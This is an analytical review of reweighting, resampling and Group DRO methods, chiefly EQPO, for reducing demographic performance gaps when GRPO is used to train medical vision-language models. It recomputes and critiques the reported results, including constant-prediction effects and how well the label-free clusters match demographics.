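F1 averaged .200 with GRPO and .286 with DRPO across eight types of image, which is the 43% gain that *QoQ-Med* reports in its abstract. DRPO scored 22% higher than PPO, the best of the other methods at .234. Weighting the domains without the clusters gave .259, so most of the gain over GRPO came from this simpler step. F1 rose most in MRI (.396 to .652) and mammography (.058 to .253), but fell in pathology (.404 to .303).

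The team also compared the two methods on a subset in which every dataset contributed an equal share of the training cases, as a stand-in for upsampling and downsampling. DRPO still did better. Because both methods trained on the balanced cases, this suggests that weighting by difficulty can improve results beyond what balancing achieves alone. The comparison does not show that reweighting works better than resampling when the original data are unbalanced.

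### How EQPO computes its weights

EQPO replaces the clusters with patient groups wherever the records give age or sex. For each batch, it

1. computes the usual GRPO advantage of every rollout;
2. computes a temperature for each dataset and for each patient group within it, using the same formula;
3. divides each advantage by both temperatures;
4. divides the results by their standard deviation over the whole batch.

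Suppose a batch has 400 majority and 4 minority cases from one dataset, with mean rewards of 0.8 and 0.4. The temperature is √404 × 0.796 = 16 for the dataset, √400 × 0.8 = 16 for the majority, and √4 × 0.4 = 0.8 for the minority. Dividing a rollout's GRPO advantage by the temperatures of its dataset and group reduces +2 to 2 ÷ (16 × 16) = 0.008 for a majority case and 2 ÷ (16 × 0.8) = 0.156 for a minority case. If every case has both right and wrong rollouts, the last step turns these values into about +0.9 and +18.

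Each minority case now counts 20 times as much as a majority case. A factor of 10 comes from the group's size and a factor of 2 from its lower mean reward. The last step keeps the overall size of the advantages constant, so part of the minority's extra weight comes from reducing the majority's.

The variance problem that An and colleagues described remains in a milder form. The four minority cases supply about 17% of the signal but 80% of the sum of squared advantages, so the update depends heavily on which four patients the batch includes. With full inverse-frequency weights, their share of the sum of squared advantages would be 99%.

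Computing advantages took less than 0.1% of training time with every method Dai and colleagues timed.

### How much of the signal the minority gets

The shares below are for a majority 100 times the size of the minority, assuming that the average case in each group produces an equally strong signal before weighting.

| Method | Weight of a minority case relative to a majority case | Minority's share of the signal |
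|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 1 | 1% |
| EQPO, equal mean rewards | 10 | 9% |
| EQPO, minority's mean reward half as high | 20 | 17% |
| Full inverse-frequency reweighting | 100 | 50% |
| Full resampling | 1, but drawn 100 times as often | 50% |

EQPO balances datasets much more strongly than it balances patient groups within a dataset. A dataset's size affects both temperatures, because a smaller dataset usually has smaller patient groups. Suppose a batch has 400 chest X-rays, split evenly between four patient groups, and a single lung ultrasound recording, all with the same mean reward. The size part of the divisor is √400 × √100 = 200 for each X-ray and 1 for the ultrasound, so the ultrasound has as much weight as 200 X-rays.

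A dataset's total weight generally depends on how it divides into patient groups, not on its size. The ultrasound dataset COVID-BLUES supplies about one case in every two batches of 512, so about 60% of batches contain none of its recordings. In the others, one or two recordings can strongly affect the whole update.

This makes the comparison with GRPO+RS harder to interpret. If the resampler balanced only age and sex, EQPO also had the advantage of balancing the seven datasets. If it balanced the datasets too, the comparison would be closer to one between two ways of balancing the same factors.

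### The argument that EQPO must narrow the gap

Dai and colleagues also offer a proof that EQPO produces smaller accuracy gaps than GRPO. The proof depends on the two assumptions mentioned earlier, that groups start with equal accuracy and that each group improves in proportion to its own updates.

Equal starting accuracy matters because EQPO gives small groups extra weight even when the model is already more accurate on them. After plain GRPO, for example, MedGemma's F1 on PAD-UFES-20 was .462 in the youngest bracket, which has only about eight test images, and .190 at ages 51 to 75. A higher mean reward lowers a group's weight, but it rarely offsets a large difference in size. If the majority is 100 times larger, the minority's mean reward would have to be ten times the majority's to cancel the extra weight.

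Even if both assumptions hold, the proof implies only that the gap would grow less under EQPO than under GRPO. The majority still gets 91% of the signal under EQPO, so by the same reasoning it improves ten times as fast as the minority. For the same total improvement, the gap would grow about a sixth less than under GRPO, because the difference between the two groups' shares falls from 98 percentage points to 82.

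Dai and colleagues also argue that the minority's early gains last. As the model moves away from its starting point, a drift penalty grows until it balances the reward, and they claim that later updates then cannot undo the allocation. This part of the argument does not apply to their experiments, which had no drift penalty.

The argument is also doubtful when there is a penalty, because the penalty depends only on how far the current model is from the reference model. A model could become worse for the minority and better for the majority while staying equally far from the reference. The argument further assumes that the strength of the reward signal stays constant, which stops being true as more cases earn identical rewards. Support for EQPO therefore has to come from the experiments.

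### Putting the most weight on the worst-off group

Group DRO ignores the size of a group and looks only at how badly the model does on it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained models to minimise the largest average loss of any group, instead of the average over all cases:

minimise max over g of (average loss in group g)

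A common way to reweight groups is to keep a weight for each one, multiply it by exp(η × loss) after every step, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. η controls how fast the weights change. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.6 and 0.2, one step with an η of 1 moves the weights to 60% and 40%. If the losses stayed the same, the first group would have 98% of the weight after ten steps.

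Group DRO worked well only when Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting its training data perfectly. In a test of recognising blond hair in photos, fully trained networks reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group with or without Group DRO. When the team stopped training early, Group DRO raised that figure to 88.3%, but average accuracy fell by about three points. A network that fits every training case has almost no loss in any group, so reweighting the groups has little effect, even if the network does badly on new cases from one of them.

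The same could happen with GRPO if a model memorised its few minority patients, because no weight, however large, changes an advantage of zero.

Combining Group DRO with GRPO also requires a new measure of loss, because the advantages in each response group average zero and so do not show how well the model performs on a patient group. The share of wrong rollouts would work, as it would for adaptive resampling. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines a separate loss-like score for each response, but applies the combination to sets of reasoning problems, such as those of similar difficulty, rather than to patients.

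### A test of different weights on language models

How strongly to weight a rare group is partly an empirical question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, studied it by training text-only language models with GRPO on four kinds of task, including mathematics and film reviews. Each training set had 4,000 examples, 75% from one kind of task and about 8% from each of the others. They compared three weights, where p is a task's share of the data:

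log(1 + 1/p), [log(1 + 1/p)]² and 1/p

DISCO multiplies the rewards by a weight before computing advantages. Ordinary GRPO would cancel this weight when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which scales by the same factor, so DISCO omits that division. EQPO keeps the division and applies its weights afterwards, so they don't cancel.

The plain logarithm, the mildest weight, had the best average in all three models in this comparison. At these proportions it makes a rare case count about three times as much as a common one, almost exactly as a square-root weight would. It beat inverse-frequency weights by 0.97 points on average, but this lead came mostly from LLaMA3.2-1B, where it scored 27.94% and inverse-frequency weights scored 25.58%. In the two Qwen models the difference was less than half a point.

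DISCO weights questions by task and also gives more weight to those the model usually gets wrong. Its benefits depended on combining the two. Weighting by task alone changed the average score by −0.26, +0.02 and +0.69 points in three models. The full method beat plain GRPO by 0.3 to 4.4 points in five of six models and matched it in the sixth.

The gains for rare tasks were sometimes large. When factual questions dominated the training data of Qwen3-0.6B, DISCO raised the model's accuracy on film reviews from 57.9% to 82.6%. When mathematics dominated, DISCO lowered accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 58.9% to 55.2%.

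Zhou and colleagues list oversampling as a possible alternative but did not test it. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with plain GRPO on a set with equal numbers from each kind of task. It averaged 46.74%, compared with 46.17% for plain GRPO and 47.80% for DISCO on the unbalanced sets. The balanced set contained more distinct examples of the rare tasks instead of repeated ones, so this comparison does not test resampling. The results support moderate weights, but differences between kinds of task are probably much larger than differences between patients with the same disease.

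### EQPO's results on the three models

The table gives the main results of Dai and colleagues. The first two measures are gaps in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Model | Training | Equal opportunity difference | Predictive parity gap | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 9.09 | 11.39 | 80.45% | .2550 |
| | GRPO+RS | 8.09 | 21.56 | 73.99% | .2657 |
| | Group DRO | 7.41 | 14.51 | 75.10% | .2586 |
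| | EQPO | 5.55 | 16.80 | 80.75% | .2647 |
| MedGemma-4B | GRPO | 6.48 | 22.42 | 80.02% | .3123 |
| | GRPO+RS | 6.66 | 23.76 | 80.76% | .2843 |
| | Group DRO | 7.37 | 16.04 | 81.19% | .3271 |
| | EQPO | 6.66 | 11.67 | 81.83% | .3218 |
| QoQ-Med3-8B | GRPO | 10.38 | 16.63 | 76.62% | .3008 |
| | GRPO+RS | 6.77 | 32.15 | 77.45% | .2767 |
| | EQPO | 5.49 | 22.66 | 78.66% | .3020 |

EQPO was more accurate than resampling in all three models. Its equal opportunity difference was smaller in two and the same in MedGemma, and its F1 was higher in two and nearly the same in Qwen. As reported, its predictive parity gap was also smaller in all three, but the corrected resampling figure for Qwen, about 15.9, is slightly below EQPO's 16.80.

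EQPO's best results relative to plain GRPO were on QoQ-Med3-8B, where it nearly halved the equal opportunity difference and reduced the F1 gap from .0918 to .0526 without lowering F1. But the predictive parity gap grew from 16.63 to 22.66 points, so the reliability of a positive diagnosis varied more between patient groups. These changes are hard to assess without repeated runs or results by dataset.

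Qwen's improvement in equal opportunity difference depends heavily on the same PAD-UFES-20 photograph that affected its resampling result. After plain GRPO, the youngest age bracket in that dataset had the highest true positive rate. After EQPO, the model apparently missed that photograph and got one more of the other seven wrong, which lowered the bracket's rate towards the others. If plain GRPO had also missed the photograph, EQPO's advantage would have been about 0.6 points instead of 3.5.

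Group DRO was less consistent. On MedGemma it had the highest F1 of the four methods, and in the repeated runs its F1 on brain scans was .724, compared with .695 for EQPO and .637 for plain GRPO. But it lowered Qwen's accuracy by more than five points. On QoQ-Med3-8B its accuracy and F1 were almost the same as after resampling (77.43% and .2764). Its F1 gap there was .0956, slightly larger than under plain GRPO.

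EQPO also did better than resampling on ten of eleven measures in the short test on QoQ-Med3-8B that added a language model's rating of the reasoning to the reward. After 50 batches, the equal opportunity difference was 6.01 points with EQPO and 7.58 with resampling, and the accuracy gaps were 8.59 and 8.95. This is limited evidence because each method was run only once and several of the measures are closely related, such as the range and the standard deviation of the same F1 scores.

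Dai and colleagues also tried several versions of EQPO and made the best one the default, but they report no similar search for the best form of resampling or Group DRO. Some of EQPO's lead could come from this extra tuning.

### What repeated training shows

MedGemma has the most complete results from repeated training, with either two or four runs per method.

| MedGemma-4B | GRPO | Group DRO | EQPO |
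|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity difference | 6.30 ± 0.25 | 7.52 ± 0.22 | 6.84 ± 0.24 |
| Predictive parity gap | 20.89 ± 2.16 | 18.20 ± 3.06 | 12.95 ± 1.82 |
| Accuracy gap | 8.57 ± 0.03 | 9.39 ± 0.61 | 8.53 ± 0.11 |
| F1 gap | .0753 ± .0059 | .0895 ± .0034 | .0724 ± .0004 |
| Accuracy | 79.38% ± 0.15 | 80.17% ± 0.31 | 80.40% ± 0.03 |
| F1 | .3134 ± .0118 | .3146 ± .0177 | .3275 ± .0007 |

EQPO clearly beat resampling on this model. Resampling had an F1 of .2825, a predictive parity gap of 24.55 points and an F1 gap of .0834. EQPO did better on all three, by much more than the variation between runs. The two methods had about the same equal opportunity difference.

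With MedGemma, EQPO was more accurate than plain GRPO, had a much smaller predictive parity gap and probably had a better F1. The gaps in accuracy and F1 between demographic groups hardly changed, and the equal opportunity difference was half a point larger. The evidence that EQPO made MedGemma's diagnoses fairer therefore comes almost entirely from predictive parity.

In repeated runs with Qwen, the equal opportunity difference averaged 5.62 ± 0.10 points with EQPO and 7.93 ± 1.64 with plain GRPO. The predictive parity gap averaged 15.42 ± 1.95 with EQPO and 17.90 ± 9.21 with GRPO, so the larger gap in Qwen's main results may be due to chance.

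### The headline gains and the constant predictions

The paper's summary reports a 27.2% improvement in predictive parity and a 12.5% improvement in F1, but these come from different models. The first is for MedGemma trained with demographic labels, which had a predictive parity gap of 11.67 points, compared with 16.04 for Group DRO. The second is for a version trained without the labels, which had an F1 of .3513, compared with .3123 for plain GRPO. The F1 gain with labels was 3.0%, and the predictive parity gap without them was 25.15 points, worse than plain GRPO's 22.42.

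EQPO's parity gain over Group DRO may also be smaller than reported. Combining the repeated-run averages for each dataset reproduces the published overall predictive parity gap for plain GRPO, resampling and EQPO, but for Group DRO it gives 14.6 points instead of the published 18.2. If 14.6 is right, EQPO's average gap was 11% smaller than Group DRO's, not 29%.

Constant predictions explain much of MedGemma's improvement over plain GRPO. After EQPO, its scores on ISIC-2020 match those of a model that labels every skin lesion benign, and its scores on VinDr-Mammo match those of a model that gives every mammogram the most common grade. Repeated runs gave the same results. Constant predictions can produce a small predictive parity gap because of how the evaluation treats diagnoses the model never makes.

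These two datasets account for 5.7 of the 7.9 points by which EQPO reduced the average gap. EQPO's lead was much smaller on the other four datasets with published results, where the gap averaged 19.4 points with EQPO, 22.0 with Group DRO, 23.3 with plain GRPO and 27.4 with resampling.

Predicting the same diagnosis every time also raised accuracy. On mammograms, MedGemma's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.8% while F1 fell from .219 to .161. EQPO does not remove the incentive to do this, because it weights datasets and patient groups but not diagnoses. It also cannot reverse the behaviour once the model always gives the same diagnosis.

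Qwen made constant or nearly constant predictions on skin cancer, brain scans and mammograms after both EQPO and plain GRPO. The EQPO version would therefore be of little use for detecting skin cancer, even though its overall accuracy was almost seven points higher than the resampling version's and its equal opportunity difference was smaller.

### Which patients gained

Dai and colleagues report that EQPO improved MedGemma's F1 in 25 of 33 patient groups, counting each group separately in each dataset. The gains were broad on chest X-rays, where F1 rose from .320 to .398 for women and from .253 to .340 for men. On HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images, F1 rose from .222 to .309 at ages 51 to 75 but fell from .383 to .302 at ages 18 to 25 and from .262 to .186 at ages 26 to 50. These drops do not support the paper's description of any losses among younger patients as minimal. On mammograms,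 F1 also fell for the oldest patients, from .238 to .205.

The count of 25 is uncertain. It is based on EQPO scores that differ from those in the paper's detailed results for MedGemma, and that probably come from another run or an earlier stage of training. In the detailed results, F1 rose in 18 groups, fell in 14 and stayed the same in one. Three of the 18 gains were .003 or less on ISIC-2020, where the model was making constant predictions. All six groups in HAM10000 did worse, as did all four age brackets on mammograms. Average F1 was also lower on both datasets in the repeated runs.

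Some of the gains look real. On brain scans, the macro-averaged true positive rate rose from .596 to .676 for men and stayed at .722 for women. The gap narrowed to less than 5 points without the loss for women that followed resampling, although the scans come from few patients. On PAD-UFES-20, F1 rose for both sexes, and the average over repeated runs rose from .243 to .362.

### Reweighting or milder balancing?

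EQPO's results on QoQ-Med3-8B suggest that the strength of the balancing matters. When Dai and colleagues replaced the square root in the temperature with the group size itself, which they describe as inverse-frequency weighting, the equal opportunity difference fell further, from 5.49 to 4.65 points, and accuracy rose from 78.66% to 79.40%. But F1 fell from .3020 to .2716, and the predictive parity gap grew from 22.66 to 29.59 points.

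The stronger weights gave F1 and predictive parity results close to those of resampling (.2767 and 32.15 points). Resampling may have lowered F1 by balancing the data too strongly, in which case stronger reweighting would have the same drawback. This explanation is tentative because each figure may come from a single run.

The stronger weights probably also favoured small datasets more than inverse-frequency weighting would. If Dai and colleagues used them for both temperatures, as in the standard method, a dataset 100 times smaller than another would get 100 times as much total weight. A recording in COVID-BLUES would get more than 600,000 times the weight of an X-ray in CheXpert with a similar patient group and mean reward. Milder weights would avoid this, but so would inverse-frequency weights that counted each dataset's size only once.

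A fairer comparison would give resampling and reweighting the same targets. With a majority 100 times the size of the minority, a square-root resampler would fill about 47 of 512 places with minority cases and draw each minority patient about nine times per pass, compared with about 50 under full resampling. If the square-root resampler matched EQPO's F1 and equal opportunity difference over several runs, a developer could get the same benefit by changing only how training draws its cases. If EQPO still did better, removing the mean reward from its temperatures could then test whether the remaining advantage came from giving more weight to patients whom the model often misdiagnoses.

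## Can training be balanced when patients' demographics are unknown?

Training can be partly balanced by using the model's own mistakes in place of demographic labels. One version of EQPO is not given patients' age or sex, and instead groups cases by how the model scores on them. It gave MedGemma the highest F1 of any method in the main comparison, but did not reliably narrow the gaps between patient groups. The groups it formed matched the patients' demographics only weakly.

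### Why labels are missing

Drawing a group's cases more often requires knowing which cases belong to the group. Group DRO and the standard form of EQPO need the same information. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* that privacy law often restricts collecting or using it. US lenders, for example, are expected to treat applicants fairly but are mostly forbidden to ask about race or sex.

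*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) defends using demographic attributes in medicine because clinics routinely collect them. But the people training a model may not receive everything a hospital records. Two of the seven datasets used to test EQPO include patients' age but not their sex.

Developers can also predict the missing labels from the images. *FairLLaVA* reports that existing software identified patients' sex from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.95 on one collection and 0.98 on another. The software's age estimates were off by six to seven years on average, and it predicted the correct age bracket for 73% of patients in one collection and 80% in the other. A sampler using those brackets would put at least a fifth of patients in the wrong group. Prediction also does not resolve a privacy objection, since it recovers information withheld by the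 patient or by law.

### Grouping cases by their rewards

The label-free version of EQPO represents each case as a vector, a list of the rewards from its ten rollouts. Within each dataset, K-means groups similar vectors into clusters by repeatedly assigning each vector to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its members. EQPO uses the number of clusters beyond which adding more barely improves the fit, with a default maximum of ten. It then treats the clusters as patient groups, giving more weight to those that are small or have low rewards.

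Dai and colleagues argue that these vectors capture patterns of difficulty that the images' appearance would not. With rewards of 0 or 1, however, a vector holds very little information about the case. The model writes each of the ten rollouts independently from the same prompt, so the order of right and wrong answers is random and only the number of right answers is informative.

K-means nevertheless treats the order as meaningful. Suppose there are four rollouts, and three cases have these rewards:

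- Case A: 1, 1, 0, 0
- Case B: 0, 0, 1, 1
- Case C: 0, 0, 0, 0

A and B are equally difficult, but they differ in all four positions, so their squared distance is 4. A differs from C, which the model always gets wrong, in only two positions, so A is closer to C than to B by the distance K-means uses. With ten rollouts, two cases that the model gets right half the time have an average squared distance of 5, the same as between either of them and a case it always gets right. Clustering on the number of right answers would remove this noise.

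K-means can still separate easy cases from hard ones if the model is nearly always right on some and nearly always wrong on others. If it splits 100 cases into 80 with a mean reward of 0.95 and 20 with a mean reward of 0.2, EQPO's temperature formula gives the same advantage 9.5 times as much weight in the harder cluster. The cluster's smaller size contributes a factor of 2 and its lower reward a factor of 4.75, so difficulty matters more than rarity here. Cases with ten wrong answers still contribute nothing to training, whatever their weight.

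Small datasets pose another problem. The published algorithm computes clusters within each batch, and a batch of 512 contains only about four brain scans and four PAD-UFES-20 photos, too few of either to reveal hidden patient groups.

### How well the clusters matched demographics

Dai and colleagues compared the clusters with the patients' hidden demographics in a QoQ-Med3-8B run and found an adjusted Rand index of 0.109. The index is based on how often two groupings agree on whether to put a pair of cases together. It is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. With two equal patient groups and two equal clusters, 0.109 would mean that about two-thirds of each cluster came from one patient group, compared with half by chance.

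Normalised mutual information was higher, at 0.355. It measures how much knowing a case's cluster reduces uncertainty about its patient group, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the groupings match exactly). Unlike the Rand index, it is not corrected for chance and tends to rise with the number of clusters. If 64 patients came equally from eight groups and each formed a cluster alone, the clusters would reveal nothing about the groups, yet normalised mutual information would be about 0.7, while the Rand index would be 0. The Rand index is therefore the better guide, and it indicates a weak match between clusters and patient groups.

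The clusters were very stable. Dai and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which is the number of pairs of cases that shared a cluster at both of two consecutive checkpoints, divided by the number that shared one at either checkpoint. The index stayed above 0.96 after the first 35% of training, and ended at 0.86 for chest X-rays and exactly 1 for the other six datasets.

Clusters can be stable without matching demographic groups. If a model calls every skin lesion benign, all ten of its answers are right for each benign lesion and wrong for each malignant one, so the clusters are the two diagnoses and never change. Patients in the malignant cluster would also tend to be older, because skin cancer is more common in older patients.

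Something similar may explain the paper's main example. In HAM10000, 73% of one cluster's patients were over 50, while the other cluster was younger. The older clusters in this dataset and in the mammograms received average weights of 2.113 and 0.936 (the paper's text and table disagree about which is which), compared with 0.001 for the majority clusters. Size enters the formula only as a square root, so size alone could produce this difference only if the majority clusters were hundreds of thousands of times larger. Most of the difference probably comes from very low rewards in the older clusters, which suggests that the method found cases the model was getting wrong.

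### Comparison with random clusters

Dai and colleagues also trained QoQ-Med3-8B once with random clusters and once without clusters, leaving only the weighting by dataset in the second case. The table also includes the two methods that use demographic labels. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Training | Uses labels | Equal opportunity difference | Predictive parity gap | Accuracy gap | Accuracy | F1 |
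|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO+RS | yes | 6.77 | 32.15 | 11.42 | 77.45% | .2767 |
| EQPO | yes | 5.49 | 22.66 | 9.28 | 78.66% | .3020 |
| EQPO, no clusters | no | 6.56 | 27.49 | 10.82 | 77.78% | .2704 |
| EQPO, random clusters | no | 6.33 | 31.76 | 9.89 | 78.18% | .2870 |
| EQPO, reward clusters | no | 5.70 | 30.59 | 7.85 | 79.20% | .2944 |

Reward clusters did better than random clusters on every measure here and gave the smallest accuracy gap in the main comparison for this model. They also beat resampling on all five measures without using any labels. But using no clusters gave smaller gaps in predictive parity and false positive rates, so the paper's statement that reward clusters outperformed both alternatives on every fairness measure is wrong.

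Using random clusters instead of none raised F1 by .0166, and switching to reward clusters added less than half that amount. Random clusters contain no information about patients, so the first gain must come from chance or from a side effect, such as the extra weight a dataset gets when it has more clusters. The 2-point improvement in the accuracy gap is more convincing, but it too may be based on a single run.

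### A high F1 and an unstable gap

MedGemma's F1 without demographic labels stayed high in repeated runs, averaging .3484 ± .0041, compared with .3275 for EQPO with labels and .3134 for plain GRPO. The gain over GRPO is more than twice the combined spread. It came mainly from chest X-rays, where F1 rose from .267 to .345, and from brain scans and PAD-UFES-20. Unlike the model trained using EQPO with labels, this one did not give the same answer for every image in the mammogram and ISIC-2020 datasets, although it still detected few skin cancers.

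The equal opportunity difference was the widest in MedGemma's main results, at 11.56 points, but averaged 9.09 ± 3.49 over repeated runs. Mammograms account for about half of that 11.56-point gap. On mammograms, the gap favoured patients over 75, whose macro-averaged true positive rate was .611, compared with about .2 in the other age brackets. In repeated runs, the mammogram gap averaged 22.13 points with a standard deviation of 26.94. If there were two runs, their gaps were about 41 and 3 points.

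This instability probably arises because few grades occur among the oldest patients, so a grade that appears in only one image can determine a third of that age bracket's score. The wide gap is therefore poor evidence that training without labels harms a patient group. The case that the method made MedGemma fairer is equally weak, because the model's predictive parity gap remained wider than with plain GRPO in the repeated runs.

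### Does it matter if the clusters are not demographic?

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters may reflect which scanner or hospital produced the images. *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (2025) lists scanner differences and local imaging protocols among the sources of unequal performance. Clustering within each dataset removes some of this variation, but one dataset, VinDr-Mammo, itself comes from two hospitals.

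However, demographic groups are not always the right ones to balance. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex, and resampling by sex did not help. Researchers later found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that these were not equally common in women and men. Once they balanced the test images for these objects, the model did equally well for both sexes.

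Alloula and colleagues recreated this problem in four datasets, including one where a pacemaker was a misleading clue to fluid around the lungs. The clue matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases for one sex and 80% for the other, so reweighting the sexes cannot bring the overall match below 80%. Balancing the four combinations of clue and diagnosis lowers it to 50%, at which point the clue no longer helps predict the diagnosis. Some other groupings gave worse results than no correction.

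A good argument for grouping cases by reward is that it can find patients the model fails on because of a feature nobody thought to label. For example, a model that relies on pacemakers will fail on patients whose pacemaker points to the wrong diagnosis, and those patients would land in the low-reward cluster even if pacemakers were not labelled.

Giving hard cases extra weight may do little for a small patient group. Suppose 20% of 1,000 majority patients and 40% of 100 minority patients are hard to diagnose. The hard cluster then has 200 majority and 40 minority patients, so minority patients make up only 17% of it, compared with 9% of all patients. The cluster would also include blurred scans and wrongly labelled cases, which should get less weight.

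In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) clustered skin images and mammograms by appearance instead of reward, using a network's internal features, then applied existing fairness methods to the clusters. The clusters matched sex, age and skin type only weakly, yet five of the six methods produced a smaller average AUC gap between demographic groups when they used the clusters than when they used the demographic labels. With the best method, the gap fell from .082 to .067 and worst-group AUC rose from .851 to .869.

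Most of the other gains were small. SWAD, one of the five methods, looks for solutions that generalise well and, as the paper describes it, does not use groups. Its gap still shrank by .006, about as much as the gaps for two of the other methods, so differences of that size may be noise.

Masroor and colleagues also prove that a demographic group's average loss cannot exceed the worst cluster's average loss. The proof assumes that each demographic group is made up of whole clusters, but their clusters mix women and men. A model could have a low average loss on a mixed cluster and still perform poorly on most of the women in it.

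Disease and age also overlap in their clusters. On HAM10000, the cluster with the most cancer was 66% malignant, and 76% of its patients were over 60. Clusters based on disease can therefore look as if they were based on demographics, which may have happened with EQPO's clusters on the same dataset.

Other researchers use clusters to find performance gaps, without necessarily training on the clusters. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports much larger gaps between discovered groups than between demographic ones. Some of that difference could be due to chance, because comparing more groups or smaller ones widens the range between best and worst. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) notes that real data have no correct grouping to check the discovered one against.

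### Adversarially reweighted learning

The method of Lahoti and colleagues, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), trains two models against each other. The learner makes predictions, and the adversary tries to raise the learner's total loss by choosing which cases get more weight:

minimise over learner, maximise over adversary: sum of (λᵢ × lossᵢ)

λᵢ = 1 + n × fᵢ ÷ (sum of all f)

Here n is the number of cases and fᵢ is the adversary's score for case i, between 0 and 1. Every case keeps a weight of at least 1. The adversary's inputs are each case's features and correct answer, so it can raise the weight only of errors that follow a pattern in those inputs. An earlier method, a form of DRO that needs no group labels, concentrates on the largest losses whether or not they have anything in common.

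Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on tables of personal data, not images. The figures are worst-group AUC, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Ordinary training | Inverse-frequency weights, with labels | DRO, without labels | ARL, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | .867 | .876 | .843 | .881 |
| Law school admission | .790 | .772 | .638 | .798 |
| Reoffending | .674 | .679 | .572 | .658 |

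ARL beat weighting with known groups on two of the three tasks. It did not help on the reoffending task, where the recorded outcomes are unreliable and the other data predicted race with only 61% accuracy, compared with 90% and 94% on the other tasks. DRO did worse than ordinary training on all three, probably because it put weight on noisy cases. Tuning DRO for overall AUC reduced the losses and gave a slight gain on the income task.

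EQPO's reward clusters resemble DRO more than ARL because they depend on how often the model fails, not on what the failed cases have in common. This makes wrong labels a particular risk. Dai and colleagues rejected ARL because it needs a second network and was designed for models with a fixed set of answers. The second problem seems solvable for diagnosis, since the share of wrong rollouts could serve as the loss. An adversary given the image's features could then search for patterns among the failures.

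### Labels for testing

Methods that train without demographic labels still need them to choose settings or check results. Alloula and colleagues note that many methods described as label-free use group labels to choose their settings. Lahoti and colleagues avoided this by tuning for overall AUC, but they still used the labels to measure the results. They acknowledge that a developer without labels could not tell whether the method had worked.

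A hospital could meet this need by recording demographics, with consent, for a separate test set. This requires far fewer labels than resampling the training data.

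## How do balancing methods fare without reinforcement learning?

Resampling has some of the same weaknesses without GRPO. In the main test with supervised fine-tuning, it narrowed some gaps between patient groups, widened others and lowered the overall quality of the model's answers. GRPO is therefore not the only cause of the mixed results, and a simpler one is that models do not always perform worst on small patient groups.

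### Removing demographic information from a model

That test comes from *FairLLaVA*, which proposes an alternative to balancing. A vision-language model turns each X-ray into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, before it writes anything. If a simple classifier can predict a patient's sex from those numbers, the model may be using sex as a shortcut for detecting disease.

Training alternates between two steps. A small classifier first learns to predict each patient's sex, race and age bracket from the hidden states. The vision-language model then learns to write accurate reports while making the classifier's task harder. The second step adds a penalty, which estimates how much demographic information the hidden states contain:

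penalty = average of ln φ(a | h) − average of ln φ(a | h′)

Here φ(a | h) is the probability that the classifier gives to a patient's true group a, based on the patient's hidden states h. In the second term, h′ comes from a different patient. Suppose half the patients are women and the classifier always gives 90% to the correct sex. The first term is ln 0.9 = −0.11. In the second term, half of the other patients are of the opposite sex, so the average of ln 0.9 and ln 0.1 is −1.20, and the penalty is about 1.1. If the classifier can only guess, both terms equal ln 0.5 and the penalty is zero.

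The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the language model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, the addition is the product of two narrow matrices, B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 32 have about 262,000 together.

Removing demographic information could also remove something medically useful, because age affects which diseases are likely. The team compared how often real and generated reports mentioned common findings in each patient group, and the rates differed by at most 7.8 percentage points. But they checked only findings present in at least 70% of a group's cases, so the comparison provides little information about uncommon diseases.

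### Resampling and reweighting as baselines

The team trained models to write the findings section of X-ray reports, using about 400,000 images from MIMIC-CXR and 87,000 from PadChest. They also trained models to answer questions about skin lesions in HAM10000. Their baselines were resampling until the groups were equal and full inverse-frequency reweighting.

The table shows the results on MIMIC-CXR when each method targeted race, age and sex together. LLaVA-Rad, an existing model for X-ray reports, represents ordinary training. GREEN is a score based on the clinically significant errors that a language model identifies. RadGraph F1 measures how well the findings and body parts in a generated report match those in the real one. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

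| Training | GREEN | Race gap | Age gap | Sex gap | RadGraph F1 | Race gap | Age gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (LLaVA-Rad) | 35.82 | 8.02 | 16.91 | 2.29 | 29.80 | 6.20 | 19.97 | 2.23 |
| Resampling | 34.61 | 15.25 | 16.05 | 1.15 | 25.55 | 7.66 | 7.49 | 0.60 |
| Reweighting | 24.38 | 5.50 | 14.93 | 0.04 | 20.76 | 5.27 | 8.58 | 1.10 |
| Information penalty | 34.32 | 9.97 | 12.29 | 1.80 | 28.52 | 3.50 | 5.60 | 0.47 |

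Resampling narrowed the age and sex gaps in both GREEN and RadGraph F1, but it nearly doubled the race gap in GREEN and lowered the RadGraph F1 score by 14%. Reweighting narrowed the age, sex and race gaps on both scores, but it lowered both overall scores by about 30%. Some of that narrowing only reflects the lower scores. As a share of the overall score, the race gap in GREEN was 22% with ordinary training and 23% with reweighting, and the age gap rose from 47% to 61%.

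Group sizes may explain why resampling widened the race gap. White patients are the largest group in MIMIC-CXR, but none of the models that *FairLLaVA* compares did best on them. Almost all did best on Black patients, who have less than half as many images. Equalising the groups therefore takes training cases away from White patients and gives more to a group that already gets better results.

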